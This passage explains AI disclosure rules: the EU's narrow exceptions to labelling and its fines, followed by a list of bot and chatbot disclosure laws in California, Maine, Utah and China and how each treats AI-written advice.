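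Providers may leave out the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one, especially if it has a humanlike voice. The exception would be less likely to cover a freight bot that says "um" than one with a robotic voice.

The exception for public text applies only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance, including the facts, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. Correcting the spelling doesn't count, and the exception lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after the review. This gives publishers an incentive to check AI-written advice, which probably protects readers better than a label would. The exception meets the demand for accountability, but readers who would rather not take advice written by an AI still won't know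 when they are taking it.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. An adviser who is legally required to disclose but doesn't therefore risks a fine on top of the other consequences of being found out.

### California, Maine, Utah and China

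Other governments have chosen different triggers for disclosure. These are the main rules as lawmakers adopted them between 2018 and 2025, and later amendments may have changed the details:

- **California, bots (Senate Bill 1001, 2018).** Nobody may use a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Advice with neither aim falls outside the law.
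- **California, patient messages (Assembly Bill 3030, 2024).** Health providers must put a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human. They needn't do so if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.
- **California, companion chatbots (Senate Bill 243, 2025).** Operators must give a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Users whom the operator knows to be minors also get a reminder at least every three hours.
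- **Maine (Legislative Document 1727, 2025).** Businesses may not use a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless they clearly notify the consumer.
- **Utah (Senate Bill 226, 2025).** Businesses must disclose an AI when a consumer clearly asks. Members of regulated professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, a category that centres on sensitive data and on personal advice about matters such as health, law and money.
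- **China (labelling measures, in force since September 2025).** AI services must add visible labels to generated content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels to its files. A label on text may come at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

Of these laws, only Utah's singles out advice. California's rule on patient messages resembles the EU's treatment of messages that a doctor has reviewed, so a health system that properly checks AI drafts before sending them could leave out the label under either rule.
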